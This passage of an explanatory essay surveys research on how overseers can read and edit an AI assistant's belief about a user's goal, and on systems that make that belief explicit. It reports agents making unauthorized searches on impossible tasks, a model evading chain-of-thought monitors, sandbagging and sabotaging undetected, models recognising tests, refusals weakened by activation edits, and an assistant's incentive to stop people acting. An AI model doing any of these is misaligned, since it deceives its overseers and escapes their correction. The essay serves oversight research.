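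METR has called for fuller investigations that would trace such conduct to particular training runs, according to The Decoder. A simpler experiment would also help test the role of goal uncertainty. Researchers could rerun impossible tasks in a secure environment, tell some agents exactly how the scorer works, give others credit for reporting that a task is impossible, and do both for a third group. If the explanation of the scorer stopped the unauthorized search for information, uncertainty about the score was probably driving it. If only the credit ended the search, the agents' main problem was that they had no acceptable way to stop.

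## Interpretability studies of whether overseers can read the belief

Researchers with access to a model's activations can decode a belief from the running model, overwrite it with another, and check whether the output changes. A one-off event like the Hugging Face incident doesn't allow this test. The results bear on a pessimistic view of amortized inference, that overseers have nothing to audit if a trained network goes straight from evidence to action.

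### Four things to audit

Suppose Alice asks Rob for somewhere nice to stay for the conference and mentions that her employer is paying. Rob books the expensive hotel without checking with her. An overseer could examine four things to judge whether Rob had good reason to be so sure.

| What the overseer examines | What it might be in Rob's case | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| The belief Rob reports | Rob says there is a 90% chance that Alice wants the hotel | Ask Rob, or read its written reasoning |
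| The belief a probe decodes | A probe returns 90% from Rob's activations | Check the probe on new conversations |
| The belief that causes the booking | Lowering the 90% to 50% makes Rob ask first | Edit the activations and watch the output |
| The prior and likelihood behind the update | A prior of 60%, and a remark that is six times as likely from someone who wants the hotel | Change the evidence and compare the beliefs |

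In an explicit design, the stored belief determines the choice, but in a trained network it may not. For example, Rob might report 90% because the assistants in its training data sounded confident, while a probe decodes 60%, and the booking might come from a habit that neither number affects.

A network may not store the prior and the likelihood separately. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so prior odds of 1.5 to 1 and a ratio of 6 give 9 to 1, or 90%. Prior odds of 1 to 1 and a ratio of 9 also give 90%. Log loss is the same for an output of 90% however the network computes it, so training does not particularly favor storing the two factors separately.

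For the coin-tossing network that Ortega and colleagues trained, the ideal forecast of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The prior assumption that every bias is equally likely appears only as the added 1 and 2, but an auditor could still infer it from the network's forecasts. The ideal forecast is 50% before the first toss and 67% after one head, whereas a network that expected nearly fair coins might go from 50% to only 52%. The martingale tests also check how a model updates without locating its prior. A prior that can't be located is harder to inspect, but this doesn't prevent the overseer from testing it, or from asking for, decoding and editing the belief that results.

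### Beliefs with a known right answer

Probes are easiest to check where researchers can calculate the correct posterior. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. If $\eta$ lists an observer's probabilities for the hidden states, the correct belief after token $x$ is

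$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting $x$. The denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the result sum to one.

One process that Shai and colleagues studied had three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the correct beliefs for this process form a fractal. The researchers used linear regression to map the transformer's activations, each a list of 64 numbers, onto the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, including for the 80% of inputs they had left out of the regression. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A regression flexible enough to produce the fractal from any activations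 would have produced it here too, so the collapse is good evidence that the pattern came from the transformer.

They also tested whether the activations held more than the next prediction. In their toy example, a process repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit, and an observer joins at an unknown point. If the observer sees 0 and then 1, the next digit must be the random one. If the observer sees 1 and then 0, the next digit is already fixed, but the observer doesn't know whether it is 0 or 1. The forecast is 50% in both cases, but knowing the position in the cycle would improve it only in the second. An overseer would similarly want to distinguish a Rob that is unsure what Alice wants from a Rob that thinks she chooses at random.

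A related process had 36 distinct beliefs, many of which gave the same next-token forecast. The transformer still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its decoded beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs ($R^2=0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) far better than they matched distances between the forecasts ($R^2=0.31$). However, Shai and colleagues found this structure only by combining activations from all layers, so a probe on the final layer alone would have missed it.

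These experiments didn't show that the transformer used the beliefs. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beliefs in Feedback* with two simulated agents that respond to each other. The transformer held its beliefs about the two agents in separate parts of its activations. If each agent has three hidden states and the signal passed between them has three values, separate beliefs need at most 10 numbers, while a joint belief needs up to 26. When the researchers replaced the belief about one agent, the edit closed about 98% of the gap between having no effect and matching the model's normal accuracy. This kind of editing was less effective for some other processes. The separation could also break down when the data recorded the agents' behaviour only coarsely, which may matter for text because people write down little of what they do.

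### Extending the method to language models

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) moved from purpose-built networks to six ordinary open language models. Each language model was given 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, with no explanation, and had to work out both how the process behaved and which state the process was in.

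Across 40 processes, linear probes recovered the correct belief about the state with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief at the last ten positions. The models' predictions then fitted the new belief roughly as well as they had fitted the original, while an unrelated belief had no such effect.

The high $R^2$ values overstate the evidence somewhat. For three of the four families of processes, probes also did surprisingly well on sequences that kept only short-range patterns, so part of the score came from recent letters. The edits may also have worked mainly by changing the part of the belief that determines the next letter. The probes decode only the belief about the current state, not the model's inferred version of $T^{(x)}$, which contains the likelihood and is somewhere in the computation.

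For most combinations of process and model, the activations at some layers yielded better predictions than the model's final output. A probe can therefore recover information that the model only partly uses, even in a task as simple as predicting the next letter.

Reading a model's beliefs is harder in ordinary language, because nobody knows the correct posterior over what a writer wants. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) points out that the hidden process determines everything in a toy language, so success there doesn't establish that models track beliefs in real text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes how several features that each respond to a different range of contexts can together form a triangle that looks like a set of mixed beliefs, although no feature encodes a mixture. According to *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), even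 beliefs about the mean and spread of a set of numbers can lie on curved surfaces, so an edit that moves activations in a straight line may take the model outside its normal range of beliefs.

### Reading and rewriting beliefs about the user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used the model's own answers as the standard because no right answer was available. They chose 13 user attributes, including income, trust in AI, and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user in each of about 58,000 conversations and recorded the probability it gave to every option. To reduce the effect of wording and option order, they varied both and averaged the results.

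Their method uses two frozen copies of the model. One copy reads the conversation, and a learned read map $A$ compresses its activation $h$ from 4,096 numbers to 128. The other copy sees only the question, and a learned write map $B$ adds the compressed vector $v$ to its activation $h'$:

$$v=Ah,\qquad h'\;\rightarrow\;h'+Bv.$$

Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the copy that was not given the conversation answers like the model that was. All the information the copy gets about the user has to pass through those 128 numbers.

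To change a belief, Holmov and colleagues took the average vector for users the model represented as having one value of an attribute, subtracted the average for another value, and wrote the difference into the model. At each method's best strength, this flipped 78% of answers on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 21% for steering with a difference between raw activations and 13% for a random change of the same size. The advantage over raw steering was smaller on the other two models, at 23 and 13 percentage points.

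Editing one attribute in Llama also flipped an average of 37% of answers about the other twelve. Some of the attributes may barely be distinct in the model, since the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a friendly style were almost parallel. If an overseer saw a probability for each of these four, all of them might reflect one general impression of the user.

The same direction affected refusals. When Holmov and colleagues pushed the inferred intent from adversarial toward benign, Llama's refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests fell from 98% to 62%. Changing the inferred gender had about as little effect as a random edit. This is good evidence that the direction influences a safety decision, and it shows that someone with write access can weaken refusals. It is less certain that the direction represents the user rather than the request, because more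 than half of the training conversations were adversarial prompts. The edit may partly have made the request look harmless.

An auditor also needs to know whether a probe works on examples unlike those used to train it. Probes trained on Llama's activations after explicit cues about the user scored 0.99 on similar examples but only 0.43 on natural conversations. (The score, macro-F1, gives rare and common answers equal weight.) Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 there. Part of the drop may have occurred because the explicit test scored probes against what the cue stated, while the natural test scored them against the model's own answers. Still, an overseer who relied on the 0.99 score would have trusted the probe too much with real users.

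The overseer sees probabilities only for attributes and values that someone listed in advance. Holmov and colleagues illustrate their method with a change in inferred income that makes the model suggest cheaper travel. Alice's overseer needs something close to this, but "wants the expensive hotel if her employer pays" isn't on the list. The list also has no option for a user who is merely confused, so that user must be classified as either benign or adversarial. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks a feature misinterprets the person's orders, and an auditor with an incomplete list could misinterpret the robot in a similar way.

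Deference also depends on how spread out the belief is, which the main tests don't measure. The maps learn from full probability distributions, but the probes predict only the most likely answer and the steering tests count only flips. A model could pass both tests even if the overseer couldn't tell a 60% belief from a 95% belief.

### Intent that a model represents but doesn't act on

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) examines a belief about something closer to what a person wants from a conversation. In each test message, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse. The opening clause suggests that they want either recognition or criticism, and the rest of the message is the same in both versions. Kwon trained a probe on seven pairs of opening phrases and tested it on an eighth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorizing words.

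The probe identified the intent perfectly in all six models tested, while a classifier that only counted words scored 48%, about the same as guessing. When the message only implied the preference (by saying the object was a birthday present, for example, or was going into a portfolio), the probe was 87% to 95% accurate. The word-counting classifier scored 65% on these messages, so their wording was a stronger clue to the intent.

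Some models nevertheless gave unwanted advice to many people who wanted recognition. The table shows how often each model withheld advice before and after Kwon steered its activations toward the recognition intent.

| Model | No unwanted feedback, normally | No unwanted feedback, after steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
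| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The three models at the top of the table had a correct representation of the person's intent available, but it often didn't determine their reply. If Rob worked this way, an overseer could decode that Alice wanted the cheap hotel even as Rob booked the expensive one.

The best layer for reading the intent also wasn't the best layer for changing the behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was perfect at layer 24, but steering there left the model at 67%, about where it started, while steering at layer 28 raised it to 100%. Kwon cautions that the same delay might appear for information that a model does act on.

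Steering also had the drawback of overriding what people had asked for. Among those who had asked for blunt criticism, the same steering cut the share who got any from 77% to 7% on one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% on another. For a different pair of intents, wanting support or wanting help, the probe worked fairly well, but steering did no better than steering in random directions.

All of these messages had one clear intent. A probe that sorts clear cases perfectly may not be informative about unclear ones, where deference matters. To test this, researchers would need messages whose senders are known to want criticism 60% of the time, and would check whether the probe returns a value near 60%.

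### The belief-action gap

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures how far an action departs from the best action under the decoded belief. Let $q$ be the decoded probabilities of the possible states, and $v(s,a)$ the value the agent seems to place on the result of action $a$ in state $s$. For the action $a$ that the agent takes, the gap is

$$R=\max_{a'}E_q[v(s,a')]-E_q[v(s,a)].$$

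The value of perfect information is how much better the agent could do if it learned the state before choosing:

$$I=E_q\big[\max_{a'}v(s,a')\big]-\max_{a'}E_q[v(s,a')].$$

Suppose a probe decodes a 60% chance that Alice wants the expensive hotel, and that the right booking is worth 10 and the wrong one −5. The expensive hotel is then worth 4 on average and the cheap one 1, so if Rob books the cheap one, $R$ is 3. With perfect information Rob would get 10 instead of 4, so $I$, the value of Alice's answer before subtracting the inconvenience of interrupting her, is 6. An overseer who could measure $I$ for a person's goal could use it to judge when Rob should ask.

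The study measures beliefs about a grid world with a key and a door, where the goal is never in doubt. It covers 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open model, and infers $v$ from the agent's choices. The researchers compared the action the model gave when forced to answer immediately with the one it gave after reasoning.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap, $R$ | 0.467 | 0.268 |
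| Value of perfect information, $I$ | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Spread of the decoded belief (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the agent's actions fitted the decoded belief better, even though that belief was more spread out. The same pattern appeared in the decisions where every probe's top prediction was correct.

$I$ probably does not measure the agent's own uncertainty here. The prompt showed the agent the entire grid, including its position, so an ideal agent would have had no uncertainty and $I$ would have been zero. On states left out of training, the probe's accuracy for the agent's position fell from 35% before reasoning to 13% after, so the extra spread may come mostly from the probe. The inferred values are also unreliable, since they predicted only 29% of held-out actions before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

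The paper also shows that overseers can't always steer an agent with a signal they can read. A probe on activations near the end of the reasoning could predict quite well how settled the agent was on an action. But pushing those activations toward a chosen action succeeded only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random push. Inserting a sentence that called the agent's second choice correct changed the agent's preference in at least 90% of cases when it was no more than 95% sure, and in 62.5% of cases when it was surer than that. The negative result applies only to the activation edits the researchers tried, and Kwon had to search for edits that worked, as did Holmov and colleagues.

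### Words the model is ready to say

Most of these methods need someone to decide in advance what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe one that doesn't. Their "Jacobian lens" lists the words that an activation makes the model more disposed to say, either now or later. For each layer, they estimate how a small change in the activation $h$ affects the model's final layer at the current and later positions, then average this over a thousand texts to get a matrix $J$. The lens gives each word in the model's vocabulary the score

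$$\mathrm{lens}(h)=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(Jh)),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix the model already uses to turn its final activations into words.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed intermediate judgements that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, such as a suspicion that search results contained a planted instruction. In alignment tests, it sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the test. Removing those representations could cause malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. In a model trained to write harmful code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

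The lens might show "luxury" and "budget" when used on Rob, although no overseer had listed either. But its scores measure how disposed the model is to say a word, not how probable a goal is. "Budget" could score highly because Rob is about to say the hotel isn't a budget one. The basic lens also handles only single-token words, while what Alice wants may take a whole sentence to describe.

The words the lens shows cover only part of what the model computes. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using these representations, it lost its more complex reasoning but still talked normally and recalled simple facts. If Rob books expensive hotels out of habit, without reasoning about Alice, the lens may not show the cause.

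Gurnee and colleagues also found evidence that what a model is prepared to report can affect what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations that nobody interrupted, and removing the representations that the training had added largely undid the improvement. It's an open question whether such training would also work for a belief about one user's goal.

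### Written reasoning that reveals less

A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, is the easiest report for an overseer to read, but it can state a decision after the model has settled on it. In the grid world, the agent's preferred action had usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text stated a commitment, the preference had typically been stable for about 500 tokens.

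The chain of thought may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra is harder to monitor through its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides encoded reasoning in ordinary text.

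OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that told the model to evade monitors. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as reporting lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard evaluations. The Stack also quotes a finding that monitorability was "significantly lower" than Sol's at most output lengths, even when monitors had the full context.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The two findings are hard to separate, because if the flagging system relies partly on the chain of thought, a model that writes less incriminating text will get fewer flags for the same behaviour.

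Astra's design could make the belief harder for overseers to read. Fortune (2026) reported that the model uses a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes anything. The safety experts Fortune spoke to worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique so far that nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

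These evaluations measure whether the text reveals misbehaviour, not whether it reveals a belief about the user. A Rob that never writes "she may not want to pay this much" may be concealing a doubt or may have none. If models did more computation between words, the text would be less useful for telling these cases apart, but overseers could still probe the activations. OpenAI similarly concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

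### Whether anything is left to audit

Amortized inference leaves internal representations that overseers can audit. In small networks, researchers have decoded the correct posterior and changed the networks' predictions by editing it. In language models, they have decoded the model's inferences about the user, and editing these has changed refusals and replies. Overseers do not yet have both a calibrated probability for what the user wants and evidence that this probability controls whether the model asks the user.

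To test for this using Alice's request, researchers could edit some copies of Rob to hold a 60% belief that she wants the expensive hotel and others to hold a 99% belief, leaving her message unchanged. With the payoffs above and a penalty of 1 for interrupting her, asking is worthwhile below about 93%. A Rob that acts on its belief should therefore ask at 60% and book at 99%, while a Rob that asks out of habit would ask in both cases. The researchers would also need to compare the decoded probabilities with what real travellers wanted, because editing a belief can show that it affects behaviour but not that it is accurate.

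They could test the likelihood by giving Rob a correction, such as Alice's stop in the trip example. The stop should raise Rob's belief that the trip is unwanted from 20% to 69%, or from 1% to about 8%. If the decoded belief rises correctly from 20% but stays at 1% when it starts there, the stop has no effect when the model is confidently wrong, which is when people most need it.

The pessimistic claim is stronger on coverage. Suppose 20 yes-or-no clues bear on what Alice wants. If the clues are independent given her goal, an explicit model needs one prior plus two likelihood ratios per clue, or 41 numbers in total, and an overseer can read them all. A network may weigh each clue differently depending on the others, and 20 clues can combine in more than a million ways. An overseer can test any one combination but not all of them, so a reassuring result in one conversation may not hold in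 the next.

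## Systems that keep an explicit belief about the user's goal

Designers can avoid part of this testing problem by making a system record its belief explicitly and compute its choice from that record. REVOIR does this for requests in ordinary language, and AssistanceZero does it for a building game with a very large number of possible goals. In both systems, a neural network still supplies the numbers used in this calculation.

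### How REVOIR decides whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treat a conversation as an assistance game in which the assistant can ask or act, and the user can answer, correct or accept. Their system, REVOIR, gives each candidate intent a weight and asks a question only if asking is worth more than acting now. In the question-answering experiments, a language model lists five intents and scores each from 0 to 10, and REVOIR divides each score by the total to get its weight.

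REVOIR estimates the value of acting by having the model draft an answer and rate how well it would serve a user with each intent. It takes the weighted average of these ratings and subtracts a penalty for long messages. To estimate the value of asking, the model proposes five questions and writes the reply that a user with each intent would give to each question. REVOIR updates the weights on the intents after each reply, and the model drafts and rates a new answer. REVOIR then averages the results for each question and subtracts a penalty for the reading and replying the user must do.

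Suppose Rob works this way and reads Alice's request for somewhere nice. This example uses invented numbers and only three intents to show the calculation.

| Candidate intent | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The conference hotel, whatever it costs | 9 | 60% |
| Somewhere comfortable within the company limit | 4.5 | 30% |
| Somewhere quiet, away from the venue | 1.5 | 10% |

A correct booking scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each question subtracts 0.1. Booking the conference hotel now has an expected score of 0.6. If Rob asks whether there is a price limit, Alice's answer separates the second intent from the other two. He then books correctly in 90% of cases, so the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Asking whether she wants to be near the venue would identify only the third intent, giving an expected score of 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. Rob therefore asks about the price limit.

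A system that asked whichever question would most reduce its uncertainty could waste Alice's time on details that don't affect the booking. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built such a system for comparison. With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, it asked up to nine questions per request and still gave slightly worse answers than REVOIR did with fewer than six.

### When acting first is better

The calculation changes if Alice can correct a booking afterwards. A question always lowers her payoff, but a correction lowers it only when Rob guesses wrong. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the largest weight, which gives 40% here. If a correction also lowers her payoff by 0.1 and cancelling carries no penalty, booking first is worth $0.6+0.4\times0.9=0.96$.

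| Situation | Book now | Ask about the price first |
|---|---|---|
| Alice can't change the booking | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Alice can change it for free | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| Alice can change it, but a wrong booking loses a deposit worth 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

Let $q$ be the chance of a wrong guess, $c_a$ the cost of a question, $c_c$ the cost of a correction, and $L$ the loss that a correction can't undo. If a question would settle the matter completely, acting first is better when

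$$q\,(c_c+L) < c_a.$$

With $L=0$, Rob should book first even if it is almost certain to be wrong. If Rob were deleting a database and a mistake caused a loss of 100, it should act first only if the chance of a mistake were below 0.1%.

REVOIR followed this logic when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct its answers. With the highest limit on message length, Llama-3.1-8B using REVOIR asked 2.6 questions per request, down from 5.6 without corrections, and users made 1.3 corrections. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were available, although users could correct them just as easily.

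These experiments covered only harmless mistakes. REVOIR's framework allows a penalty for wrong actions, but the question-answering tests penalized only long messages. An engineer who gave the same system access to a live database would have to add a penalty for damage, or the system would treat a mistaken deletion as no worse than a wrong answer to a trivia question.

Acting first also relies on people noticing mistakes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had human annotators judge answers that the simulated user had accepted or rejected. The annotators agreed with most acceptances but with only 8 of 18 rejections. In most cases where they accepted an answer the simulated user had rejected, the answer looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. Real users may therefore miss errors that REVOIR relies on them to correct.

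### Results in a simulated kitchen

ADAPT is a test in which an assistant prepares breakfast in a text-based kitchen for a simulated user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The table gives the share of preferences each method satisfied for users whose profiles were available for training or as examples. All methods used the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

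| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 0 |
| ReAct, which writes out a thought before each action | 36.1% | 2.3 |
| Reflection-DPO, a model fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 9.8 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 2.0 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 22.2 |
| REVOIR with example profiles | 58.8% | 2.1 |
| Knows the preferences in advance | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR outperformed the fine-tuned model while asking about a fifth as many questions. Its highest figure slightly overstates its performance, because the examples in its prompt included the profile of the user it was serving. With new users it satisfied 56.0%, compared with 42.9% for the fine-tuned model, so it kept most of its advantage.

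Writing down a belief wasn't enough by itself. One version of REVOIR kept six complete profiles, each with a weight. Without examples, it satisfied about 35% of preferences, no better than ReAct. The successful version listed 16 separate preferences, each with its own probability. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues credit the separate tracking, which lets the system ask about one preference at a time. However, the successful version's prompt also listed nine topics to consider, including drinks, side dishes and dietary restrictions. The prompt for complete profiles had no such checklist, so some of the improvement may have come from it.

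More reasoning didn't work as well as the calculation. When GPT-5.4-mini answered ambiguous questions with ReAct, it asked very few clarifying questions at reasoning efforts above "low", and its answers didn't improve consistently. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer instead of considering whether it needed more information. Similarly, Qwen3.5-9B escalated less when it reasoned without being told the costs.

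Surprisingly, one of the simplest methods outscored every method that asked clarifying questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with reasoning switched on, covered several interpretations in one answer. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring didn't penalize long answers. This strategy works for a user who wants information, but not for one who wants a hotel booked, because Rob can't book every hotel Alice might have meant.

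### AssistanceZero

REVOIR reasons with a ready-made language model, whereas *AssistanceZero*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, trains a network from scratch to play an assistance game. A person builds a house from a blueprint in a simplified version of the block-building game Minecraft. The assistant can see the person's actions but not the blueprint. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

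The network stores its belief about the house as a probability for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations. It also predicts the person's next action. During training, the assistant uses both to simulate possible sequences of moves and choose the one with the best expected result. Another part of the network learns to copy these choices.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that goes from observations to actions without planning from a separate belief. PPO could build a house when given the goal, but it barely helped when the goal was hidden. Its best version built 7% of the house, compared with 27% for AssistanceZero. Training the PPO network to also predict the house reduced the best version's contribution from 7% to 3%. This suggests that AssistanceZero's advantage came from planning with the prediction, and that adding a readable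 belief to a network won't necessarily improve its choices.

The researchers also compared AssistanceZero with a network that learned to predict human builders' actions and then to imitate an expert assistant, much as developers fine-tune chatbots on example replies. With a simulated builder, the imitator completed 3% of the house and AssistanceZero 26%. Sixteen participants rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and a human expert's at 4.0. The gap between the two systems may be partly due to limited training data, since the researchers had recorded only nine sessions with the expert.

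*AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as an alternative to preference training, their main rival, but does not compare the two directly because the researchers decided that people would find it too hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. The experiment therefore supports assistance games only over imitation in this setting.

The participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the person broke one block, the assistant broke the rest of that layer. It treated the correction as evidence about the goal, not just as an instruction about one block.

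### What an overseer can check

REVOIR's written belief lets an overseer check how wrong a score would have to be to change the decision, which is hard to do with a probe. In the invented example where Alice can't change the booking, asking about the price adds 0.3 to the value, which equals the weight on the company-limit intent. Rob should therefore ask whenever that weight is above 10%. The score of 4.5 would have to fall below about 1.2 to change the decision. An overseer who distrusts the exact score might still be confident that it should be higher than that.

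An overseer can also change the penalty for asking a question without retraining. The overseer can then tell whether a system acted because it was sure of the user's goal or because its designer set a high penalty for interrupting the user. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could only infer this from behaviour.

The scores are harder to check. REVOIR's language model gives a one-sentence reason with each score, but the reason might not be what produced the number. In the experiments, the same model proposed the intents, simulated the user's replies and rated the results. If that model omits the possibility that Alice cares about noise, it won't list a quiet hotel as an intent, its simulated Alice won't ask for one, and its ratings won't penalize a noisy one. The calculation would then be consistent but give high confidence to a wrong answer. Using different models for different roles might expose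 some of these errors, unless the models all omit the same possibility.

A goal that the model never lists gets no probability. REVOIR's weights always add up to 100%, so leaving out the right intent raises the probabilities of the others. If there were a 20% chance that Alice wanted something outside the list, the conference hotel's true probability would be 48% instead of 60%. REVOIR can revise its list after every message, which helps if Alice says something unexpected. But the revision comes too late if the first list has already made Rob confident enough to book a non-refundable room without asking.

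AssistanceZero's table covers every possible house but leaves out how the blocks depend on each other. Suppose the assistant is unsure whether a wall has one more layer of 20 blocks. The table would show 50% for each block if the assistant expects either all 20 or none, and also if it thinks each block has an even chance of being there regardless of the others. When the person breaks one block, the assistant may become sure that the others don't belong either, but no one could have predicted this from the table. The knowledge that connects the blocks is in the network's weights. REVOIR's list of 16 separate preferences has the same limitation.

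AssistanceZero did just as well with planning turned off after training. The part of the network that had learned to copy the planned moves completed 27% of the house on its own. Turning off planning saves computation, but the assistant no longer calculates its moves from the table. An overseer could still read the 11,000 probabilities, but would need the kind of editing experiment that researchers use on language models to find out whether the information behind them affected the assistant's actions.

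### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes keeping the belief in a system with no goals of its own. Their "Scientist AI" would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Both would represent uncertainty explicitly.

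The system could act as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability were too high. For example, if Rob proposed the expensive hotel, the guardrail might estimate a 40% chance that Alice would object. With a limit of 5%, it would block the booking however confident Rob was. Like Carey's separate shutdown module, this protection doesn't depend on the agent doubting itself. But Carey wanted a module small enough for engineers to verify, and a model of the whole world would be large.

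LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to develop the idea, describes two features meant to keep the predictor honest. First, the training data would separate facts from statements about them. If Alice wrote "my employer is paying", the data would record as fact that she wrote it, and whether her employer is paying would be a separate question with its own probability. Second, the predictor would be trained without feedback about the consequences of its predictions so that, as LawZero puts it, it has no incentive to influence events. This would also remove the pressure from reward training that drives a model's output probabilities toward certainty.

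Bengio and colleagues argue that such a system would become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation brings the system closer to it. The argument is plausible for approximation errors but weaker for errors in the starting assumptions, because the prior, the type of model and the data determine the predictor's outputs, according to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. If the prior excludes what Alice wants, more computation will not correct the error.

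Scientist AI might not be much easier to inspect than current models, at least at first. *AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the short-term plans use neural networks for both the world model and the inference engine. The long-term plan, according to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), is to train both from scratch, possibly with GFlowNets, networks that learn to sample candidate theories in proportion to their scores. An overseer could read the resulting theories and probabilities but would still have to test how the networks produced them.

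### Cost and competitiveness

REVOIR needs no training and works with existing models, so developers could add it to an assistant fairly easily. Its main drawback is the extra computation. With five questions and five intents, it generates 25 imagined replies at each turn, plus the new scores and answers that follow from them. On Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR used four to eight times as many tokens as ReAct and gave about equally good answers, but at the lowest setting it asked half as many questions. The extra computation mainly saved the user's time, which is probably worthwhile for a business traveller but not for a company answering millions of trivial requests.

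REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and its kitchen version asks all its questions before it starts cooking. A coding agent that discovers a missing requirement halfway through a task would need a more flexible method. AssistanceZero handles long sequences of actions, but it needs a realistic simulation of the person. Assistants did worst when the simulated builders they trained with were too close to perfectly rational. For language models, *AssistanceZero* suggests training on whole conversations with another language model as the simulated user. This would reward asking useful questions, but the assistant's belief about the user's goal could remain entirely implicit.

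Competitiveness is a more serious problem for Scientist AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for the 80,000 Hours podcast in April 2026, reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice as in theory. They also worry that leading AI models are advancing so quickly, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter. Bengio now believes the same predictor could be turned into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, it would be more commercially attractive. Developers could also use it only as a guardrail, without replacing existing agents, but it would still need to interpret what a more capable agent was doing.

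These objections are stronger for some uses than for others. Computing the value of a question is worthwhile when a mistake would be serious and the likely intents are easy to list, as with a payment or a file deletion. It is much less promising for open-ended work, because the list may omit an important possibility.

### No test of shutdown

Neither REVOIR's experiments nor AssistanceZero's included a shutdown command. REVOIR's simulated users could end a conversation, but the assistant had no way to stop them from doing so. In AssistanceZero's Minecraft game, people could undo the assistant's work but couldn't switch it off. The case for Scientist AI has so far rested mainly on theoretical arguments.

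The AssistanceZero paper describes one way an assistant could lose the incentive to defer. Some of the PPO experiments rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks, to make the training signal clearer. The paper warns that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could place the blocks itself. An explicit belief about the goal wouldn't remove this incentive to interfere, because the assistant and the person would no longer share a payoff.

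A stop command could also expose a weakness in how REVOIR updates its belief. Suppose Alice writes "stop" while Rob's list contains only the three hotels she might want. The command fits none of them, so the language model might give each a score of 1. After REVOIR rescales the scores, each hotel has a weight of one third, and Rob would still believe that Alice wants a hotel but be less sure which one. The language model would have to add "no longer wants a booking" to the list and give it a high score for her message to count as a reason to stop. A test of shutdown would need to check whether the model does this, and whether Rob then stops even when a booking is nearly complete.
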